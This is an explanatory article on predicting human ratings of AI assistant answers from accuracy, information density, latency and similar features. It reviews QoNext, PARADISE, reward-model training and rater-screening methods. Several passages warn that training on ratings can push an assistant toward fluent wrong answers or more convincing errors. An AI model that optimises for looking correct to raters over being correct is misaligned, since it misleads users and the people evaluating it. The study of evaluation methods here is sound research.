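# Predicting human ratings of AI assistant answers from accuracy, information density, latency and other features

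## Ratings, features and the predictor that links them

Developers of AI assistants ask people to rate answers, for example from 1 to 5, and then fit a statistical model, called a predictor, that estimates those ratings from measurable properties of the answer and its delivery. Developers can use the predictor in place of human raters for new answers, and it may show which properties the ratings depend on.

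*QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment in which one question asks how to handle colleagues you dislike but have to work with. One answer is correct but repetitive, stating three times in a single paragraph that "communication is an effective tool for solving problems". A terse version would give the same advice once. A wrong version would give bad advice, like an answer to another question in the experiment, on what makes a conversation interesting, which recommends that one person talk for two hours while everyone else nods. Delivery can also vary, with the text appearing without a break or stopping for seven seconds halfway. In an invented example, a reader might give the correct, terse, uninterrupted answer a 5, the same words with the pause a 4, and the wrong answer a 2 at any speed. The research problem is to find out how much each difference affects the rating.

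The answer matters because developers use such judgements to train and rank assistants. They often fit a reward model, which assigns a score to any answer, and then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. If people rate fluent wrong answers above halting correct ones, this training will push the assistant towards fluent wrong answers.

### Ratings and votes

A rating is a number a person gives to one answer. A vote is a person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, sometimes with a tie as a third option. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) describe the trade-off between them in *Peering Through Preferences*. A rating shows how good an answer is, but people find it hard to choose a number for something like a poem in Shakespearean style. A vote is easier to give but doesn't show how much better one answer is than the other.

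The difference carries over into the training of a reward model. For ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescale each score to a value $a'$ between 0 and 1 and fit a function $f$ that makes the squared error

$$\left[\sigma(f(x,y)) - a'\right]^2$$

small on average, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For votes, they fit a function $g$ that makes

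$$-\log \sigma\left(g(x,y_a) - g(x,y_b)\right)$$

small, where $y_a$ is the answer that the person preferred. Only the difference between two scores enters the second formula. Add 10 to every score and nothing changes, so votes alone cannot reveal whether both answers are excellent or both are poor.

One weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes of 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. Annotators who compared pairs stayed somewhat closer to the group's consensus. However, votes between two answers can depend on which comes first. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which used language models as judges, the bias from presentation order was 1.23 times the median improvement that published comparisons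 claim. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of this bias. Most of the field now compares pairs, including Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and votes on the same pairs of answers, then turned the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beats one rated 4. In 500 comparisons by people, the ratings and votes disagreed 58% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict because it counts a tie on one side and a preference on the other as a disagreement. Ties were likely in the ratings, since about 80% of the answers scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale. People also disagreed with each other. One annotator's votes matched the majority of three others in only 62.7% of cases, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The pairs on which ratings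 and votes disagreed were also the ones that raters saw as closer in quality.

Part of the disagreement looks systematic, though. Annotators gave higher ratings to denser answers but preferred accuracy when they compared two answers side by side. So a study of ratings and a study of votes could both be correct and still find different features most important. Whether people rate or vote also affects which system comes out ahead. Bansal and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers. In human votes, the vote-trained system led the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained system led it by only 5.3. In human ratings, their leads were 4 and 5 points respectively.

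### Features and the weighted sum

A feature is a measurable property of an answer or its delivery that the analyst gives to the predictor. A computer can count words and time a pause; somebody has to judge whether an answer is correct. The simplest predictor is linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{predicted rating} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

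Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the features, $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are their weights, and $b_0$ is the predicted rating when every feature is zero. The usual method, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted ratings.

The third column below gives average ratings (again invented) for the terse answers only, both correct and wrong, with and without the pause.

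| Answer | Pause | Average rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | none | 4.5 | 4.45 |
| Correct | 7 seconds | 3.7 | 3.75 |
| Wrong | none | 2.1 | 2.15 |
| Wrong | 7 seconds | 1.5 | 1.45 |

Least squares gives

$$\text{predicted rating} = 2.15 + 2.3 \times \text{correct} - 0.1 \times \text{seconds of pause},$$

where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the correct answer with the pause, the sum is 2.15 + 2.3 − 0.7 = 3.75. The formula also covers answers that nobody has rated: a correct one with a three-second pause should get about 4.15.

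Every prediction is off by 0.05 because the pause lowers the rating of a correct answer by 0.8 points and that of a wrong answer by 0.6, but the formula subtracts 0.7 from both. Adding the product of "correct" and "seconds of pause" as a feature would remove this error. But the formula would then have four adjustable numbers for four data points, so it could fit any four ratings, even random ones, and its perfect fit would not be evidence that it works on a fifth answer.

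### Predicting a rating and explaining it

A model can predict ratings well without showing what people care about. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explanatory modelling, which tests hypotheses about causes, from predictive modelling, which estimates outcomes for new observations. Both often use the same regression, but prediction requires only a stable association.

If the better assistant in a dataset also writes longer answers, word count will predict the ratings quite well, but padding a wrong answer will not improve its rating. Conversely, if every assistant in the data streams text at the same speed, speed cannot help predict the ratings, even though a slower assistant would annoy people.

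Shmueli gives the formal reason why the two aims pull apart. The expected squared error of a prediction splits into three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{Var}(Y) + \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat f).$$

$\text{Var}(Y)$ is variation that would remain even with the right model and perfect estimates, such as two people giving the same answer a 3 and a 4. Bias comes from a model of the wrong form, for instance one that omits a feature that matters. $\text{Var}(\hat f)$ arises because the analyst estimates the weights from a limited sample, and another sample would have given different weights. An analyst who wants to explain ratings tries above all to reduce bias, while one who wants to predict them tries to reduce the total error. A model that leaves out a real cause can therefore predict better than the correct model if the data give only a poor estimate of that cause's weight. This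 also means that a feature that doesn't improve a predictor may still affect how people rate answers.

If researchers run an experiment in which they choose at random which answers get a pause, pauses will not tend to fall on wrong or long answers. The weight on the pause then estimates the effect of the pause itself on ratings, at least for the raters and answers in that experiment. Shmueli notes that social scientists mostly run regressions on observational data instead and rely on theory to identify causes.

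### PARADISE

The idea of predicting users' judgements from a weighted sum is older than language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed it for spoken dialogue systems, such as a telephone service for train times. They started from a comparison that earlier researchers could not settle. One system confirmed each detail explicitly and completed more tasks. Another confirmed details in passing, and its dialogues were about half as long. Which is better depends on how much success is worth in terms of length, and Walker and colleagues proposed to get that exchange rate from users' own satisfaction ratings. Their formula is

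$$\text{Performance} = \alpha \cdot N(\kappa) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \cdot N(c_i).$$

The term $\kappa$ (kappa) measures task success: how often the details exchanged, such as the departure city, match the ones the user was supposed to convey or obtain, corrected for chance. With $P(A)$ as the observed agreement and $P(E)$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P(A)-P(E)}{1-P(E)},$$

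so 1 means complete success and 0 means no better than guessing. Each $c_i$ is a cost, for example elapsed time, the number of utterances, or the number of utterances spent on repairing misunderstandings. $N$ puts all of these on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A dialogue of 23 utterances, where the mean is 38.6 and the standard deviation 18.9, gets −0.83. Without this step the weight on seconds and the weight on utterances would not be comparable. Finally, $\alpha$ and the $w_i$ are the weights, which come from a regression of user satisfaction on success and costs.

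Walker and colleagues illustrated the method with invented data for sixteen users. The regression gave a weight of .40 to task success and .78 to repairs, and these two features accounted for 92% of the variance in satisfaction. The system with lower task success scored higher overall because it needed far fewer repairs, though the difference was not statistically significant. The number of utterances dropped out of the formula, partly because it correlated at 0.91 with the number of repairs, so its absence does not show that users are indifferent to it.

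Walker, Litman and colleagues then applied the method to two real telephone systems, ELVIS for email and TOOT for train schedules, in *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Agents with PARADISE*. They suggested that a system could also learn to improve its behaviour by using a fitted formula as feedback, which is close to how reward models are used today. It is less certain that a formula fitted on one system can predict satisfaction with another. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports tests of this, in which the predictions were much better for TOOT than for another system, ANNIE.

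*The PARADISE Evaluation Framework* (Hajdinjak and Mihelič, 2006) describes two experiments with a weather information service, with 76 and 68 users. The two equations for predicting users' satisfaction with how the service managed the dialogue had no feature in common, though a person steered the conversation in the first experiment and software did so in the second. Hajdinjak and Mihelič also warn that when features correlate above about 0.7, small changes in the data can shift the weights a lot. Weights from a single set of dialogues are weak evidence for a general claim about users.

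The method is still in use. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to work with GitHub's Copilot assistant to assess whether a medical records system met privacy and security requirements. Three of 21 candidate features remained in the final equation, and task success was the last to be dropped. Satisfaction tended to be lower when responses were wordy and when many turns handed over information, and higher when the assistant took the initiative.

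With only 32 dialogues, the regression could easily have missed a real effect of success. The participants' agreement with the assistant's verdicts on the requirements is more informative. It averaged 3.27 out of 4, although those verdicts scored just 0.381 against the experts' on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Accuracy can raise a rating only if the rater can recognise it. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues therefore advise against optimising an assistant on their equation, because doing so would probably make its errors more convincing.

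### Quality of experience, from video to language models

Engineers of telephone and video networks use a similar method to predict quality of experience, which Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) define in *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* as the "degree of user delight or annoyance with an application or service". In a typical study, the engineers make versions of a video with known faults, such as lower picture quality or a delay. A panel rates every version, and the average rating for each condition is its mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union has standardised how to run such panels for video. The engineers then fit a model that predicts the score from the delay and picture quality, so that an operator can estimate how viewers would rate a video without asking them. In these studies, engineers set the delay and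 picture quality themselves, whereas PARADISE takes most of its costs from dialogues as they occur.

Researchers in this tradition were late to study text. Pham and colleagues had German speakers rate machine-written summaries and translations on pairs of adjectives, such as simple and complicated, and found four underlying dimensions for each task. Only complexity appeared in both. They told participants to ignore the content as far as possible, so the study has little bearing on whether people reward a correct answer.

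QoNext attempts to apply the whole procedure to conversations with language models, including their content. Guo and colleagues chose five features based on earlier research and an open-ended survey of 150 users. Two features describe the content. Content accuracy is whether the answer is factually correct and logically consistent, and information density is how much of the answer serves the question rather than repeating or digressing. The other three describe the delivery: output speed, the duration of a pause, and the pause's position in the answer. The researchers set the value of each feature themselves, collected ratings of the resulting combinations, and trained a model to predict the average rating. They also randomised which content and which delivery a participant saw, so if fast answers get better ratings than slow ones, this is unlikely to be because the fast ones happened to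 be correct.

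## Defining the features and giving each answer a value

A predictor needs a number for every feature of every answer. Researchers can set that number when they produce the answer, ask people or a language model to judge it, or compute it from the text.

When researchers set a feature's value themselves, they get the best evidence about causes, but the results hold only for the levels they chose and for answers made to order, which may differ from what assistants normally write. Judges can score ordinary answers, including on qualities that no program can count, such as whether advice is sound. But judges disagree, and one who likes an answer may score it higher on every feature. Computing a value takes little effort and gives the same result each time, and it works well for length and speed. For a quality like accuracy, a program can only count something that might correlate with it, such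 as names and numbers, and the analyst has to check that it does. Judged and computed values also aren't randomly assigned, so other differences between the answers could explain the ratings.

### The levels in QoNext

Guo and colleagues used these levels for their five features:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Content accuracy | 0 (substantial factual or logical flaws) or 1 (correct and consistent) |
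| Information density | 0 (wordy or off the point) or 1 (focused, without repetition) |
| Output speed | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 seconds per token |
| Latency duration | 3, 5 or 7 seconds |
| Latency position | 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 of the way through the answer |

A token is the unit in which a language model produces text, usually a word or part of one. Speed is measured in seconds per token, so the smallest number is the fastest. Guo and colleagues took the delivery levels from earlier research on waiting, which found that people tolerated waits of two or three seconds, lost patience at about five and showed stress at seven. A pause at position 0 comes before the first word, so it lengthens the time to first token. They included position 0.75 because people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end.

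Multiplying the numbers of levels gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations per question. With 54 questions there are 7,776 possible conditions, and Guo and colleagues obtained average ratings for 1,020 of them. A balanced grid has the advantage that its features do not rise and fall together, unlike utterances and repairs in the invented PARADISE data.

Every answer in the grid pauses for at least three seconds, so the ratings can show how much worse a seven-second pause is than a three-second one, but not how much worse a three-second pause is than none.

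Delivery is easy to set exactly. A program printed each answer token by token and inserted the pause. Participants watched video recordings of the result, so a slow browser or network could not change the timing.

Guo and colleagues gave accuracy and density two levels each, partly to make the differences easier for participants to notice. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote four answers to each question, one for every combination of accuracy and density. It wrote some from direct prompts and adapted others from existing benchmark samples. The questions covered five topics, from general knowledge to personal growth. Three other language models (GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3) checked whether the answers met the intended levels, and experts then verified each answer by hand.

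### The published example answers

Guo and colleagues print five of the 216 answers. Two of the three low-density ones are padded with repeated sentences. One is the advice on disliked colleagues. The other, on what to wear to a friend's house, recommends "simple canvas shoes or casual sandals" in two identical consecutive sentences. About a quarter of its 370 words are repetition.

Assistants rarely pad their answers by writing the same sentence twice in a row. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) lists more typical padding: restating the prompt, generic caveats, and openings such as "Great question!". A reader who sees a sentence repeated may lower the rating because it looks like a malfunction, not because the answer is slow to get to the point.

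Guo and colleagues kept answer lengths similar in QoNext, so a low-density answer contains less information in the same space. For example, the repetitive outfit answer is about as long as a dense one on quantum entanglement. The comparison therefore cannot show whether people would prefer a shorter answer with the same content.

The stated length of 300 to 400 characters in English does not fit the examples. The quantum answer has about 380 words and well over 2,000 characters, so "characters" is probably a mistake for "words". The unit also affects delivery time, since 400 words take several times as long to appear as 400 characters.

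The examples of inaccurate answers are mostly absurd advice. The question about interesting conversations has no factually correct answer. Besides the two-hour monologue, the response recommends banning humour and discussing the weather for three hours. Another question comes from someone who often feels "not good enough", and the response recommends daily self-criticism and impossible goals. Readers can see that this advice is bad without the special knowledge they would need to spot a wrong date or a wrong dose of a medicine.

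The quantum answer, by contrast, is labelled 1 for both accuracy and density, but it wrongly states that information passes instantly between entangled particles, and it adds that entanglement seems to escape the speed-of-light limit. Measurements of two entangled particles are correlated, but each result on its own looks random, so nobody can use the particles to send a message. The answer also spends a paragraph on quantum computing and communication, which the question did not ask about, so its density label is doubtful too. Neither the three models nor the experts caught the error about information. Five examples are too few to estimate how common such errors are, but Guo and colleagues have released the dataset, so others could check.

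### What imperfect labels do to a predictor

Suppose that wrong answers get an average rating of $\mu$ and that accuracy adds $\beta$ points. Suppose also that a share $p$ of the answers labelled accurate are really wrong, and a share $q$ of those labelled inaccurate are really right. The two groups then have average ratings of $\mu + \beta(1-p)$ and $\mu + \beta q$, and a regression on the labels finds the difference:

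$$\beta(1-p) - \beta q = \beta(1-p-q).$$

Labelling errors make a feature look less important than it is. In the invented example with the seven-second pause, accuracy was worth 2.3 points. If one in ten answers labelled accurate were actually inaccurate, and all the other labels were right, the estimate would fall to 2.07.

This calculation assumes that raters notice the errors. A rater who knows little physics will probably give the quantum answer the same score as a correct one. In that case the wrong label does not hurt the prediction, but the weight on accuracy measures how much people reward answers that look correct to them.

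Absurd answers instead raise the weight on accuracy, because they widen the ratings gap between accurate and inaccurate answers beyond what ordinary mistakes would produce. Because accuracy has only two values, the regression can't learn how people rate partly accurate answers. A predictor trained on these labels would have to treat an answer with one wrong date either as fully accurate or as no more accurate than advice never to listen to anyone. It would also predict the same rating for every answer with the same five feature values, whatever the question.

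Randomisation ensures that differences in ratings come from the texts, but the texts differ in more than accuracy. The bad advice is also harmful, cold in tone and sometimes self-contradictory, and the regression assigns the combined effect to "accuracy". QoNext is therefore good evidence that people give low ratings to obviously bad content, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to the plausible errors that assistants usually make.

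### Asking people to judge accuracy and amount of information

*Quantifying the Influence of Evaluation Aspects on Long-Form Response Assessment* (Kamoda, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used finer scales on more natural answers. Its 300 questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and each had two answers from forum users and two from ChatGPT. Three crowdworkers rated each of the 1,200 answers for factuality, from 0 to 3, and for amount of information, from −1 (not enough) to 1 (too much), with 0 as the ideal. Kamoda and colleagues considered a yes-or-no label too coarse for factuality because one answer contains many factual statements. The workers also rated formality and overall acceptability, and they had ten web pages for checking facts.

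One question was why people hate the sound of their own recorded voice. A short answer from a forum user scored 1.7 for factuality and −1.0 for amount of information, meaning all three workers wanted more. QoNext's density feature would miss this fault because it separates focused answers from padded ones, and an answer that is too short can still be focused. For their regression, Kamoda and colleagues replaced each score $a$ for amount of information with $-|a|$, the negative of its distance from the ideal. This treats too little and too much information as equally bad, though people might not.

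The workers agreed less about factuality than about amount of information. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.31 for factuality and 0.50 for amount of information. All three workers gave different scores for factuality on 19% of the answers and for amount of information on 4%, although the scale for amount of information had three options instead of four. One possible reason is that checking a claim takes more knowledge or effort than judging whether an answer is too long or too short.

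Random disagreement in a feature's scores tends to shrink its weight, much as wrong labels do. But the halo effect may enlarge it. The same workers scored the features and the overall acceptability on the same page, so a good general impression of an answer could have raised all its scores at once. The study does not show which bias is larger. Using separate groups for the feature scores and the overall ratings would remove most of the halo effect.

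A language model can judge the features instead. Kamoda and colleagues gave GPT-4 the instructions and one worked example. On average, it scored factuality 0.24 points higher than the workers, but amount of information only 0.04 points higher. Llama 2, a smaller model trained on some of the workers' scores, scored factuality 0.43 points higher than they did. GPT-4 agreed with the workers less about factuality when it was shown three of the web excerpts they had seen, perhaps because it relied too much on so few excerpts. Both models date from 2023, and newer ones probably check facts better. The workers also often disagreed with each other, so some of the gap could be their error.

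### Other measures of density

Whether a sentence helps answer the question depends on what the person asking needs. Measures of information density handle this in different ways and can give the same answer quite different scores.

Some papers ask a judge to rate verbosity or conciseness. *SAGE* (2025) rates verbosity from 0 to 4. A very long answer gets a 4 whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so a high score does not imply low information density. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a language model rates conciseness from 0 to 5 after reading only the answer. Without the question, the model can find a repeated sentence but cannot recognise a digression.

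Borisov and colleagues compare each answer with the shortest one that would be correct, clear and sufficient. If the answer has $L$ characters and this baseline has $B$, the excess is

$$\max(0,\; L - B).$$

Borisov and colleagues measure verbosity as the number of characters an answer has beyond a baseline, the shortest sufficient answer, because length alone doesn't separate needed content from padding. For the capital of Australia, the baseline would be "Canberra", which has 8 characters. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37, so its excess is 29. Verbosity is measured separately from correctness, so the wrong answer "Sydney" also gets a perfect score of 0. The method depends on people agreeing about the shortest sufficient answer, so it doesn't work for questions like how to deal with difficult colleagues. Borisov and colleagues therefore chose 304 prompts that need only a fact,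 a line of code or a request to clarify, and they revised or removed prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing.

Another approach compares each answer with a reference answer. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) calculates information density as word-overlap precision, roughly the share of an answer's words that also occur in the reference, multiplied by a penalty for excess length. This gives a low score to a correct answer that uses different words, and it can give a high score to a wrong answer that reuses most of the reference's words. Kamoda and colleagues tested related word-overlap scores without the length penalty and found correlations with overall acceptability of at most 0.19, compared with 0.22 for length alone.

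Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, need no reference. A language model shortens the answer in three ways: it paraphrases it as a summary, picks out the most relevant sentences, and deletes every unnecessary word. It then checks that each version keeps the meaning and all the names and dates. The score is the average of three ratios,

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{summary}}{\text{original}} + \frac{\text{extract}}{\text{original}} + \frac{\text{pruned text}}{\text{original}}\right),$$

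where each term is a length in words. (The published description defines the numerators as the number of words removed, but then wordy answers would score highest, which contradicts the reported results.) Cutting only the repeated sentences from QoNext's outfit answer would bring the last ratio down to about 0.76.

To test the measure, Ghafari and colleagues took answers to questions based on 50 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o write padded versions of them. Three people then rated how concise the answers were. The best version of the measure ranked the answers fairly similarly to people, with a rank correlation of 0.628. When the researchers asked a GPT model to score conciseness from 0 to 10, the correlation was −0.108, not distinguishable from zero. In choices between two answers, the measure agreed with people in 90 to 94% of cases, while asking the model directly did so in only 39%. Guessing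 would give 50%, so there was probably a problem with the prompt or set-up for the direct question, and the comparison may overstate the new measure's advantage.

The test also has the same limitation as QoNext, because a model added the padding on instruction. A measure based on compression should detect repetition well but may miss digressions. The quantum answer's paragraph on computing and communication contains distinct information, so removing it would change the meaning, and the measure might count it as essential. Ghafari and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that disclosures required by financial regulators may look redundant even though the answer needs them.

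### Twelve text features in the PRISM reanalysis

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) computed all their features from the text. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated up to four models' answers to the same prompt. Participants first said how much seven qualities mattered to them and, after each conversation, rated their chosen answer on those qualities. Chen and colleagues designed a text proxy for each quality, which they could compare with the participants' ratings of that quality.

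| Quality | Text proxy | Association with perceived quality |
|---|---|---|
| Well written and coherent | Absence of three defects: a cut-off ending, an invented continuation of the dialogue, many repeated three-word sequences | 0.09 |
| Multiple viewpoints | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.08 |
| Reflects the user's values | Similarity in meaning to the user's description of themselves | 0.02 |
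| Factual and informative | Numbers and capitalised words (except at the start of a sentence) per 100 words | 0.01 |
| Helpful and relevant | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 0.01 |
| Creative | Variety of vocabulary | 0.01 |
| Safe | Phrases of caution, such as advice to see a professional | −0.01 |

The other five features are length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, phrases that praise or validate the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". None of them represents a quality in the survey. For length, Chen and colleagues used the logarithm of the word count, so going from 50 to 100 words counts as much as from 100 to 200. They expressed each feature relative to the other answers to the same prompt.

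The last column comes from regressing each perceived quality on all twelve features. It gives the change in that quality, in standard deviations, when the chosen answer's lead over its rivals on the proxy grows by one standard deviation. Only the proxies for coherence and viewpoints show a clear link. The proxy for being factual and informative, which Chen and colleagues call informational density, has an association of 0.01 with perceived factuality, compared with 0.09 for length. Length does not seem to be masking the proxy's effect, since the proxy reaches only 0.02 on its own. Using the chosen answer's own values, without subtracting those of its rivals, raises the association to 0.07 for relevance to the prompt and 0.16 for length, but informational density is still only at 0.00.

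This proxy fails because it scores "Napoleon died in 1921" as high as "Napoleon died in 1821". It would also barely separate an answer that QoNext labels dense from one that it labels padded, because the quantum answer contains one word that counts, "Einstein", and the repetitive outfit answer contains at least one, "T-shirt". The outfit answer would instead score badly on coherence, because more than 10% of its three-word sequences are repeats. Word lists have similar problems. For example, the caution list includes "risk" and "safety", so a history of the insurance industry would score as cautious.

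Participants rated the seven qualities only for answers they had chosen, and most of those ratings were near the top of the scale. This leaves little variation to explain and probably weakens all the associations. The ratings also measure perceived factuality, and nobody checked the answers' facts independently, so a proxy could in principle track real accuracy that readers overlook. But a few badly chosen proxies don't explain the weak results. When Chen and colleagues combined all twelve features with weights fitted to people's perceptions, the combinations still correlated at only 0.01 to 0.12 with the perceptions of other participants.

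A small weight on a text proxy is therefore poor evidence that people do not care about the quality it stands for. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said a quality mattered to them also rewarded it more in their ratings. They found no such pattern on average with text proxies, but it appeared when they measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer. These perceptions are averaged over many people, so they are less noisy than a single proxy, which may explain part of the difference. But the averages describe a model in general, so they cannot show whether a particular answer was accurate.

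## Collecting ratings and turning them into a target

A predictor also needs a target, the number it learns to reproduce for each answer. To compute the target in QoNext, Guo and colleagues standardised the participants' scores, removed some raters and averaged the remaining scores. Each step changes what a predictor can learn.

### The rating sessions

More than 70 native speakers of Chinese or English took part, each in their own language. In each session, a participant watched a video of one answer to each of the 54 questions and rated each answer. Participants could return for up to three more sessions, with the same questions but different answers and delivery. The 292 sessions produced 15,768 ratings (292 × 54).

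Each rating consists of three whole-number scores from 1 to 5, for overall impression, content (accuracy and relevance) and responsiveness (speed and fluidity). The overall impression is the main target, and Guo and colleagues meant it to cover both content and delivery.

No participant rated the same version of an answer twice, so anyone who did all four sessions presumably saw all four versions of every answer. They might have watched the advice to talk for two hours after seeing a sensible answer to the same question, and the contrast could have lowered their rating further.

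The overall mix of answers may also affect ratings. The International Telecommunication Union's standard for rating television pictures, ITU (2012), describes tests of this with pictures at four laboratories. With two of the three rating methods, the same picture tended to score higher among mostly bad pictures than among mostly good ones. Two of the four versions of each QoNext answer are deliberately inaccurate, so raters may have scored an ordinary correct answer higher than they would have among other correct answers.

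### Standardising each rater's scores

Because people use the scale differently, a condition that happened to draw several harsh raters would look worse than it was. Guo and colleagues therefore standardise each rater's scores, much as PARADISE standardises its features:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $x$ is the score, $\mu$ is the mean of this rater's scores on the same scale, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores. Suppose a generous rater gives six answers 5, 5, 4, 4, 3 and 3. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so a 3 becomes (3 − 4)/0.82 = −1.22. The 4s become 0 and the 5s become 1.22.

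Suppose a second rater gives the same six answers 5, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1. The mean is 3, the standard deviation is twice the first rater's, and the standardised scores are again 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the two people differ only in how they use numbers, standardising removes noise that no feature of the answers could predict. But if the second rater really found the worst answers terrible and the first found them mediocre, standardising removes a real difference of opinion. It also magnifies small differences in the scores of someone who rates nearly everything a 4, including differences caused by careless clicks.

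Guo and colleagues then rescaled the standardised scores to run from 1 to 5 again. A 4 on this scale means that raters scored the answer above their average in an experiment where many answers were flawed, not that they gave it a 4. A predictor fitted to this target can predict which of two QoNext conditions people would prefer, but not whether they would call either of them good.

### Which raters to drop

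Guo and colleagues excluded raters whose standardised scores went above 2 or below −2, and raters whose rank correlation with the group's average scores was below 0.5.

The first rule is odd as Guo and colleagues describe it. Someone with a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8 would get a standardised score of −2.75 for a single rating of 2, and would be removed even if everybody else had also given that answer a 2. The ITU television standard they cite instead compares each score with the other viewers' scores for the same item. It counts a score as outlying if it is more than two standard deviations from the group's mean, or about 4.5 if the scores are far from normally distributed. A viewer is removed only if more than 5% of their scores are outlying and these are fairly evenly split between too high and too low. For example, a viewer with six outlying scores out of 54 would be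 removed if three were too high and three too low, but kept if all six were too low. The method therefore removes erratic viewers but not harsh ones. ITU also restricts it to small panels, for example those with fewer than 20 people. Guo and colleagues may have followed this procedure and summarised it loosely.

The two rules removed 594 ratings, which is 11 × 54, so Guo and colleagues seem to have dropped 11 whole sessions. They do not say how many each rule removed. NTIA's *subject screening*, a US government guide to such experiments, calls for reporting the exact reason for every exclusion. It also suggests analysing the data with and without the excluded people, especially when there are many.

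The correlation rule removes people who click at random, but it can also remove careful people with unusual tastes. Suppose most of the panel ranks answers mainly by accuracy and one participant ranks them only by speed. Accuracy and speed are unrelated in QoNext by design, so this participant's ranking will have little in common with the group's, and the rule will remove it. The remaining ratings then agree more with each other and depend more on accuracy. A predictor will fit them better without being any better at predicting the ratings of everyone who took part.

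Excluding these raters probably had little effect on the target in QoNext, because their 594 ratings are only 3.8% of the total. If those ratings were spread evenly over the conditions, even a four-point difference between the excluded raters and the rest would have moved each average by only 0.15. The same rule would do more harm on a panel with less agreement, where many honest raters would fall below 0.5.

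### Averages and individuals

The remaining 15,174 ratings went into 1,020 mean opinion scores, about 15 ratings each. Averaging $N$ independent ratings divides the random part of their spread by $\sqrt{N}$, and $\sqrt{15}$ is 3.9. If individual ratings of one condition have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.9 points, the average has a standard error of 0.23. ITU recommends showing every average with a 95% confidence interval,

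$$\text{average} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}},$$

which here is plus or minus 0.46. Two conditions whose averages differ by 0.3 might therefore be equally good.

Less noise in the target lets any predictor reach a higher correlation with it, but the result is a prediction about a group. If half the raters give an answer 5 and the other half give it 1, the average is 3, a score that nobody gave. In a milder case, suppose a predictor typically misses a condition's true average by 0.4 points, and individuals typically differ from that average by 0.9. For one person, its typical miss is

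$$\sqrt{0.4^2+0.9^2} \approx 0.98,$$

more than twice as large.

Averages also don't show how much raters disagree, because raters can disagree widely within a condition without changing its average. Guo and colleagues report that the mean opinion scores of accurate answers lie close together near the top of the scale, and they take this as a sign that raters agreed with each other. It shows only that different accurate conditions had similar averages. Likewise, a wide spread of averages at the middle speed does not show that people differ in how they feel about that speed. The spread of individual ratings within each condition would show how much raters disagreed in both cases.

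### Personality types

Guo and colleagues looked for individual differences using the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types along four dimensions, such as extraversion versus introversion. They concluded that extraverts are more sensitive to waiting and that "intuitive" types depend slightly more on information density.

The analysis does not support this. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of variables along which a dataset varies most. According to the published formula, the variables are the values of the five features, without the ratings, so the components describe the design of the experiment. With five unrelated variables on a common scale, each component should account for about 20% of the variance and the first two for about 40%. Guo and colleagues report slightly more than 40%.

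When components are this close in size, small chance differences in the conditions each group saw can change how the variables combine. Such chance differences could easily explain the difference between extraverts and introverts. The researchers could test this by regressing the ratings on pause duration separately for each group and comparing the weights, though with about 70 people the comparison would be imprecise.

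Guo and colleagues sorted the conditions into those with mean opinion scores below 2, between 2 and 4, and above 4, then compared topics within each group. They found hardly any differences between topics in the upper two groups and inferred that topic matters little once quality is decent. But every score in the top group lies between 4 and 5, so the topics could not have differed much there. A topic that tends to get low ratings would mostly show up as having fewer conditions in that group.

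### Three scales or one impression?

Across conditions, the average overall score correlates at 0.93 with the average content score and at 0.47 with the average responsiveness score. Guo and colleagues conclude that people judge an answer primarily by its content and secondarily by its delivery. They add that content and responsiveness correlate even more weakly with each other, so people seem to perceive the two separately.

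However, the same person gave all three scores to the same video, so the halo effect may be at work here too. The published correlations contain some evidence of it. Given how strongly content ($C$) and responsiveness ($R$) each correlate with the overall score ($O$), their correlation with each other cannot be lower than

$$r_{CO}\,r_{RO} - \sqrt{(1-r_{CO}^2)(1-r_{RO}^2)} = 0.44 - 0.32 \approx 0.11.$$

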